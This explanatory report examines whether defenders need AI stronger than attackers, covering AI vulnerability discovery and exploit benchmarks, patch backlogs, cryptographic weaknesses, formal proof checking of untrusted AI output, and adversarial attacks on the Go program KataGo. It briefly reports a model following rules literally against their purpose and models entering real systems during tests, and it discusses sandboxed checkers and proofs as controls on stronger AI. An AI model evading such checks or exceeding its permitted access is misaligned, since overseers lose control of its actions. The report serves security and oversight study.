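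The company then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours and left hundreds of suspected flaws to check. AISLE's researchers, with help from AI coding assistants, looked closely at the 30 to 40 the scanner rated most likely to be real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. AISLE paid less than $100 in total to run the models for this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and its other tests, not counting its researchers' time.

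The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort does not report that the scanner found the difficult OpenBSD flaw.

Others have had some success with older models. According to flyingpenguin (2026), a security blog critical of Anthropic, the researcher Niels Provos found previously unknown flaws with two older Claude models and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In an independent rerun, a researcher called clearbluejar got eight findings in two minutes for 75 cents, two of which matched flaws that Anthropic had publicized. At that price, the run probably covered only a small part of an operating system.

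### When nobody gives a hint

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, got the opposite result. It gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open models the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, let them use tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the exact function.

AISLE wrote its instructions after Anthropic had published the flaws, and aimed them at the class of errors that includes the FreeBSD flaw. That may have made the flaw easier to find, but it doesn't explain the new bugs the scanner found elsewhere in the kernel. A more likely explanation for the difference is that weaker models need a security expert to tell them what to look for and to check their answers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview little more than a request to find a vulnerability. A company with good security engineers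 may therefore do well with a cheap model, while one without them has more to gain from the strongest.

Two real projects that tried Mythos Preview also had very different results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the model found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer program used by billions of devices. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. But a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

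Curl is much smaller than a web browser, and its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, which had found a dozen or more vulnerabilities. It may be close to defensive saturation, with few flaws left to find, whereas Firefox still had many. The comparison between the two versions of Firefox does not show how hard Mozilla searched each time, so some of the increase may come from greater effort. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said that it had not revealed any new classes of flaw. This is some evidence against there being many flaws that only a superior mind can find, at least at this level of ability.

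Epoch AI had the same problem separating skill from effort. Its count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had just paid for an enormous search, and OpenAI's Daybreak program added more money, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

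An attacker who finds a flaw still has to build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The strongest model had a much clearer advantage at building exploits than at finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons made the two models look equal because testers used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy to separate them.

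The gap was especially large on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs from websites. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* explains that the benchmark scores how close a model gets to the highest level, being able to run any command. Mythos Preview reached that level on 16 to 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two, but Mythos Preview cost far more to run.

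Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that the security company Bugcrowd launched ExploitBench with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Bugcrowd sells security testing, and Anthropic worked with the test's developers to measure its own model. Bugcrowd calls the test independent, but both companies gain from attention to AI hacking.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a test in which the company XBOW gives models old versions of web applications with known vulnerabilities. To pass, a model must find a vulnerability and demonstrate a working attack within 80 steps. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. XBOW also found that access to the live site mattered more than access to the code, but it has an interest in that finding because it sells simulated attacks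 on live websites.

XBOW also found that Mythos Preview was often not the best value. Suppose an older model, Opus 4.6, misses 40 of 100 flaws. Mythos Preview, with 42% fewer misses, would miss 23. But each Opus 4.6 token costs a fifth as much, so a defender could afford to search again with Opus 4.6, and if the misses were independent, only 16 flaws would remain after the second search. More searches will not help if the remaining flaws are beyond the older model's ability. XBOW usually advises running GPT-5.5 for longer, which suggests that repeated searches do find many of the flaws missed at first.

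A defender often doesn't need to exploit flaws, which is where the strongest model has its clearest lead. An attacker must find a flaw and then build a working exploit, but a maintainer who finds the same flaw can repair it without one. This helps a weaker defender against a stronger attacker, as long as the defender can recognize the flaw.

However, skill at exploitation also helps with triage, which means sorting real flaws from false alarms and serious ones from trivial ones, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which may be its main advantage for defenders who already had good flaw-finding tools. AISLE's skeptical reviews achieve some of the same effect more cheaply, but its researchers still had to check the most promising results.

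Mythos Preview was better at attacking than Opus 4.6 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5, but it scored lower when XBOW tested whether models could tell which commands might harm a live website. It judged 77.8% of cases correctly, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for Haiku 4.5. XBOW had tuned its instructions for Haiku, which gave that model an advantage. XBOW also noticed that Mythos Preview tended to follow rules literally and ignore their purpose, which is worrying because models in the same family have entered real systems during tests.

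### More flaws than people can repair

Anthropic estimated that by May 22 it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, of which they had patched 75. It gave three reasons why the number of patches was low. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of those periods had not ended. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some repairs. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly so they had more time to write patches.

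Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they are not comparable with 75 of 530. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the all-severity totals for May. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives the totals for November, which include flaws found by the company's other models.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
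| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share that had been patched doubled. Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some repairs go unannounced and some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check are false alarms.

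November 2 was also almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, and Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview had a lead of about that length in exploitation. If attackers were seven months behind Anthropic, they would have caught up with its April model around November 2, when maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. A smarter model would have found more flaws in that time but would not by itself have given volunteers more hours to deal with them.

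Critics doubt some of Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), who reportedly advises AISLE, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the company's public list of findings in the project's fifth month. The dashboard showed 421 patches, but the list showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and ways to decide which to fix first.

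These problems make the number of serious flaws uncertain, but they do not suggest that most of the findings are false. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, though the firms work for Anthropic and maintainers sometimes disagree. Garrity says that of five reports about curl, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms, while Epoch AI counts four false alarms.

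Companies can repair their own code much faster. Anthropic's Claude Security tool, which uses the weaker Opus 4.7, helped business customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Many of these may have been easier to repair or less serious than the open-source flaws, but the companies could also change their code as soon as they were satisfied with a patch, without waiting for an outside volunteer. For repair, authority over the software and enough staff seem to matter more than the strongest model.

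### Organizations that patch late

A patch protects only people who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to update. Many have escaped harm because they were not worth an attacker's time. A skilled hacker probably won't spend a week breaking into a small clinic to earn $500, but if AI can do the work for $10, the clinic and thousands like it become worthwhile targets.

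AI also gives these organizations less time to install patches. When a maintainer publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new code and see where the flaw was. If a clinic takes 60 days to install the patch and attackers need 30 days to turn the published change into an attack, the clinic is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the clinic is exposed for 59 days, even though the attackers have not discovered any new flaw. The paper therefore argues that trailing-edge organizations will need to make repairs faster than today's best-defended companies do.

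Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter in August warning that organizations such as hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare. Several of the companies sell AI or security products, but much of the useful preparation requires neither. Anthropic recommends installing updates faster, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping detailed records of network activity. The last two help even against a flaw that nobody has patched. A hospital that can't afford to replace an old scanner can disconnect it from the internet.

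### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws are in the mathematics that protects data, and a defender may have to replace the whole cryptographic method to remove them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

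In a more serious joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

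In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused, and the joint statement does not announce a pause.

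The strongest models gave their owners early knowledge of a danger. But two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, so a third laboratory may not be far behind. Most organizations will probably take longer to change their encryption than a third laboratory will take to catch up. Even a quick change would not protect messages that an opponent has already copied and can keep until it can read them.

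The defense does not require a model as strong as the attacker's. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. It needs engineers, money and a complete list of everywhere it uses the old methods.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. If responsible researchers paused, an adversary could still find the same weakness. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and the two AI companies that cite her argument have an interest in continuing their work.

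Her argument is strongest before defenders know about a weakness, because they cannot prepare for a danger nobody has found. Once the government has told everyone to replace a method, developing a more complete attack on it adds less to their safety and gives a thief more to steal. Pausing that work could be reasonable even if rivals will eventually catch up, since every extra month lets more organizations replace the method.

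The same reasoning does not support a pause on testing the replacements. Many of them rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and on November 30 Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum attack on some lattice schemes. Goldwasser says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use, and the companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses in their joint statement. If the replacements have a serious flaw, defenders would much rather learn of it before moving the whole internet onto them.

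## Checking proofs and verified software

A maintainer who receives hundreds of reports of software flaws may need hours to find out which are real. If each report came with a complete formal proof, a small program containing no security knowledge could check it. Such a program is the clearest example of a weak checker that a much stronger party cannot fool, provided someone has specified exactly what the proof must establish.

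### How a small program checks a long proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. People and AI models write the proofs with large, complicated tools, but nobody has to trust those tools, because a small part of Lean called the kernel rechecks every step. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the kernel has about 5,000 lines of code and only checks whether a given proof establishes a given statement.

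Suppose a proof uses the rule "if a number is even, its square is even" to show that the square of 6 is even. The kernel checks that the proof has established both the rule and the fact that 6 is even. If the proof has only established that 4 is even, the kernel rejects it, however clever the other steps are. The kernel checks every step this way, back to definitions and a few basic assumptions called axioms.

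On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes about n^2.25 steps (an exponent of 9/4). Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the 111-page proof argues by contradiction. A faster method would let someone compress certain networks of calculations repeatedly, until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

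Nobody could establish this by testing every method, because there are infinitely many. A mathematician would need years of training to follow the argument, but the kernel only checks that each step follows from earlier ones. That check doesn't depend on what a matrix is for or why anyone thought of the compression.

A proof checker can be far less intelligent than whoever wrote the proof, but it needs more computing resources as proofs get longer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

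### Whether the statement is the right one

Someone still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Xena points out that a programmer could easily write this using Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero. The statement would then be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof.

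Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made a mistake of this kind. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used this to write a statement that looked like Goldbach's conjecture but allowed 3 and 3 as the two primes for every even number from 6 upward, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

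Less deliberate mismatches are common. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 290 came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) add in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the original argument may still contain an error.

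The formal statement of the matrix result is short and readable. It counts each addition, subtraction and multiplication as one step, and requires the output to be exactly the product of the two matrices. It leaves out methods that use division, although the paper covers them. Maier considers this a small gap, because the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't improve the exponent in number systems with infinitely many elements.

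Other statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger at Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult of them. A defender can rely on a stronger AI to find the proof, but has to understand what it asked the AI to prove.

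### A false proof that passed

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a programming error. A week-old version of nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer, accepted it because of a different error. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

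A believer in the superiority claim would expect a clever attacker to beat a simple checker this way. The logic was sound, but the program that applied it had a flaw its designers had missed. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues that Lean's kernel does too much, which leaves more room for such flaws. Its author also doubted the value of second checkers, knowing of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel missed. But an OpenAI researcher then used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and the second checker nanoda caught every one the AI found.

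The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter procedure for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". The user first writes the statement to be proved in a trusted environment. A tool called Comparator then processes the untrusted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and runs one or more checkers on it. Reservoir's *Comparator* says that the tool also confirms that the proof establishes the user's statement and uses only permitted axioms. An attacker would have to escape from the sandbox, find an error in Comparator itself, or get past all the checkers at once.

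### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

A checker can sometimes test an answer without a proof. In 1977, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for matrix multiplication. Suppose a powerful computer receives two matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that it presents as their product. The checker chooses a random list r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. It accepts C if

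A(Br) = Cr.

If C is correct, the two sides always match. For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the powerful computer returns 23 instead of 22. If r is (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (23, 50), so the checker rejects the answer. It also rejects the answer if r is (1, 1). If r is (0, 0) or (1, 0), the wrong number is multiplied by zero, so the checker misses the error.

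A wrong answer of any size passes at most half the time. If C is wrong, AB − C contains at least one nonzero number d. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing the entry that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides by d in one row, so the sides cannot match in both cases.

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) gives the cost of a round as three products of a matrix and a list. Each takes about n² multiplications. If the checker chooses a new random list each time, then after k rounds

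cost ≈ 3kn², and chance of accepting a wrong answer ≤ (1/2)^k.

The table applies this to matrices with a million rows and columns.

| Rounds | Multiplications | Greatest chance of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 trillion | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 30 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 60 trillion | 1 in a million |
| 40 | 120 trillion | 1 in a trillion |

Computing the product from scratch by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, or a million trillion, which is thousands of times more than even 40 rounds of the test. The test saves much less compared with the best method that could exist. If a method took exactly n^2.25 steps, or about 32 trillion, the test would save nothing beyond ten rounds. In general, k rounds save nothing over such a method once 3k reaches n^0.25. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026)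 sets out a method with this exponent, but exponents describe how work grows for very large matrices and leave out overheads, which can be enormous.

The checker can also avoid repeated rounds by choosing from a larger set of numbers than 0 and 1. *Maverick* (2026) notes that in a finite number system with q elements, a wrong answer passes a single round with probability at most 1/q. If q is about a billion, one round is as reliable as 30 rounds with zeros and ones. But *Maverick* adds that the test saves no work when multiplying a matrix by a single list, because checking the answer takes about as many steps as computing it.

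The checker must choose r after receiving C, because if the powerful computer had r in advance, it could produce errors that cancel out in the test. When *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) appeared, nobody knew of a comparably fast test that did not use randomness. As with surprise inspections of AI chips, the weaker party can catch the stronger one because the stronger one cannot predict what will be checked.

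### Questioning an unlimited prover

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a more general method, the interactive proof, in 1985. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may be lying. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) uses Freivalds' test as an example, but many protocols involve several rounds of questions and answers.

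A color-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other is green. The man puts the balls behind his back, secretly swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and will guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. After enough correct answers, the man can be confident that the colors differ, even though he can't see the difference.

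In 1990, the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed that a verifier with limited time can check any answer that a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. For example, it can check which player can force a win in some games on very large boards. The verifier needs random numbers and a prover that can solve the problem, but it does not need to be able to solve the problem itself.

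These guarantees apply only to questions with an exact mathematical meaning, so there is no such protocol for finding out whether a new law would make people happier. When weaker AI models judge the work of stronger ones without such a guarantee, they succeed less often as the gap in ability widens, and the size of the drop depends on the task.

### Why no program can recognize every virus

It would be convenient if a defender could simply examine any program and determine whether it was malicious. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can do this without mistakes. Suppose somebody had written a perfect virus detector. An attacker could include a copy of it in a new program that did the following:

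1. Run the detector on this program.
2. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, do nothing harmful.
3. If it classifies the program as harmless, infect other programs.

Either classification would be wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) extends the argument to show that complete defense against viruses is infeasible in large classes of computer systems. Henry Gordon Rice had proved a broader theorem in 1953, which says that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other parts of malware analysis, such as detecting programs that wait for a particular trigger before doing harm.

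Even a superintelligent detector could not recognize every malicious program by inspecting it, because the proof applies to every detector that runs as a program.

The result rules out only a perfect detector, so a useful one can still exist. Cohen notes that every virus can be detected by some program, but that an attacker can also write a virus to evade any particular detector. For example, if a detector looks for 1234567 in the first line of a program, an attacker can change the line to 123456. Here the more inventive side does have an advantage. Cohen also suggests looking for unusual behavior and accepting some errors, but an attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay just below it. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that defenders have to redefine the problem.

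### Programs that arrive with a proof

One way to redefine it is to make the author of a program prove that it is safe. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this for programs that run inside the core of an operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the method in more detail:

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the parts of memory that a visiting program may read.
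2. The program's author writes a proof that the program follows the policy and sends both to the owner.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program itself exactly what the proof must establish, and checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program. Otherwise it refuses.

Necula's example is a short program that adds up a list of numbers. The proof shows that the program starts with a valid list, still has one each time it repeats its main loop, and therefore never reads memory outside the list. Finding such a proof can be difficult, but the program's author has to do it. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the program still follows the policy.

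This does not contradict Cohen or Rice, because the owner no longer tries to classify every program correctly. The computer will refuse some safe programs because their programmers could not prove them safe. These false positives make some extra work for the programmers but don't put the owner at risk. The computer would even refuse Cohen's self-contradictory program, which could not exploit the refusal because it would never run.

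The idea is now in use for Linux, which lets users load small "BPF" programs into the core of the operating system. A system called BCF lets users supply proofs for some of these programs. *Keel* (2026) replaces BCF's proof checker with one verified in Lean. *Keel* still relies on an unverified part of Linux to work out what each proof must establish.

Proof-carrying code protects only against what the policy forbids. A program that reads only permitted memory might still send a hospital's patient records to a criminal if the policy doesn't mention the network. The method also protects only computers whose owners insist on proofs, so it will not stop an attacker from designing a pathogen on a private computer.

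### What a verified system guarantees

seL4 is a small operating-system core that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research center NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The proof rules out many common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, whatever an attacker does. The proof and its supporting tools took about 20 person-years.

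In tests for DARPA, a US military research agency, professional hackers attacked an unmanned helicopter whose computer ran the seL4 kernel. Even when they started with control of one part of the system, they could not reach the flight controls. They were almost certainly better at hacking than the kernel's designers, but the kernel had no flaw of the kind they needed.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the startup code, about 600 lines of lower-level code and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. Researchers later extended the proof to the machine instructions on some processors, and proved that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's data. But the proof of secrecy does not cover information that leaks through timing. If an operation takes slightly longer when a secret number is large, an attacker may be able to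 work out the number by timing the operation repeatedly, without breaking any rule in the specification.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three other verified systems, each of which coordinated several computers over a network. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network or the files, from gaps in the specifications, and from the verification tools. Some could crash a server or give users wrong results.

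AI-assisted testing has found the same pattern more recently. In April 2026, the blog kirancodes.me reported two bugs affecting a file-compression library with verified code. One was in the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified, and the other was in the Lean software that runs the library. A 156-byte file could trigger the second bug. An attacker can exploit code that a proof doesn't cover, so the unverified parts still need the same layers of defense as ordinary software.

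### Proofs written by AI

Twenty person-years is too much work for most software, but AI could greatly reduce the work verification takes. In the 2025 paper *A benchmark for vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic verification, but on only 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks were much smaller than an operating system.

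Proof checkers were harder to verify. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) noted that after 30 years of work, nobody had produced a fully verified kernel for the family of logics that Lean belongs to. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026) announced one called con-leche. Claude wrote the kernel and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner of Lean's development organization closely supervised the work.

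In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he began with a different design on July 30 and gave it up after several weeks because it was too slow. Con-leche became part of Lean less than three months after that first attempt. It can check Lean's main mathematics library, which has 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

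Con-leche still depends on other software. The official Lean kernel checked its proof, and an error in the compiler could make the finished program behave differently from the one that Claude verified. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. To get past both versions, a false proof would have to exploit errors in two unrelated compilers. A checker can verify a proof about another checker without being more intelligent than it, so proof checking doesn't require an endless series of ever-stronger checkers.

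Proof size may become a greater problem. According to de Moura, one AI-era proof already has more than 50 million lines, and some Lean users have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. Lean's independent checkers cannot yet handle proofs of that length, so its developers are working on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

### Provably safe AI and the physical world

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that proofs are the only reliable way to control AI much smarter than people, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem or do what is physically impossible. Under their proposal, a powerful but untrusted AI would write a program and a proof that the program met a safety specification, and people would run the program only if a simple checker accepted the proof. Other AI tools would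 extract what neural networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. Specially designed chips would not run anything without the required proof.

If this worked, the most capable AI in the world would not need to be trustworthy. It would do the difficult design work, while people kept control of the specification and the checker. Proofs can already provide something close to this for small programs with precisely defined tasks.

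In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replied that proofs are about symbols and mathematical models, and apply to the physical world only as far as the models match it. To prove that a DNA-making machine will never produce a dangerous virus, someone would need a precise definition of "dangerous" and a model of how every possible sequence could affect the human body. Biologists are nowhere near having such a model. Engineers would also need accurate measurements of the real machine, and someone would have to inspect it to confirm that it still matched the description in the proof.

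Dickson's objection is strong against guarantees about outcomes, such as "this AI will never harm anyone", but weaker against narrow rules. An engineer could prove that the machine's software makes only sequences from an approved list, so that even a brilliant hacker who attacked the software couldn't order anything else. Biologists would still have the hard job of deciding which sequences to approve. The proof also would not stop a thief from opening the machine and replacing its controller. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend hardware that detects tampering, but a proof that the hardware works would again rely on a physical model, and an attacker could look for a method of tampering that the model left out.

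The plan also has to work against attackers who do not want to take part. Millions of AI chips already in use do not require proofs, and their owners could keep running unproved programs on them. Governments would have to replace or monitor these chips, which proofs cannot do.

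## A superhuman Go program beaten by weak opponents

A burglar alarm or a proof checker can hold off an opponent far cleverer than itself. Researchers have used the board game Go to test the opposite case, whether being able to out-think every attacker makes a defender safe. A program that plays better than any person lost most of its games against an opponent that a beginner can beat. This result cannot refute the claim that a defender must out-think every attacker, because the claim is that this ability is necessary, not that it is enough. But building the strongest system in the world is much less worthwhile if weak attackers can still defeat it.

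In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and wins by controlling more of the board. The program, KataGo, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and KataGo searches possible continuations before choosing a move. It plays better when it examines more positions.

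### How strong KataGo is

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that without search, the best KataGo network of the time played like a weak professional, and that it played better than any person once it examined more than 128 positions per move. At 512 positions they put its rating at 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human player, a gap that means winning about 98% of games. They estimated the rating by comparing people with older programs, and those programs with KataGo. This method assumes that a player who beats a champion can also beat everyone the champion beats, an assumption their own experiment showed can be false.

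A match in July 2026 gave more direct evidence that the best human player still needs help to beat KataGo by ordinary means. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), but he started each game with two extra stones on the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values this head start at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He still lost the first game badly, and he won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up part of his lead each time.

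### An attacker that loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It began by playing at random and practiced against fixed versions of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The researchers started it against early, weak versions, moved it to stronger ones as it improved, and then let KataGo search more deeply. The attacker had no access to the internals of KataGo's network, but it could query the network for its move in any position and plan accordingly.

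Their first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, this attacker lost every game. But the rule created a new weakness, because it forced KataGo to move instead of passing in some situations where any move would lose stones.

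The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program. It used about 14% as much computing power as they estimated for KataGo, and found a different trick that also worked against KataGo without the repair:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
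| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures could be off by about ten percentage points, because each comes from only 50 games. Even so, examining more positions protected KataGo surprisingly little. Examining 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%, and can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. When the researchers let KataGo examine a billion possibilities in each of five positions from games it had lost, it chose a losing move every time.

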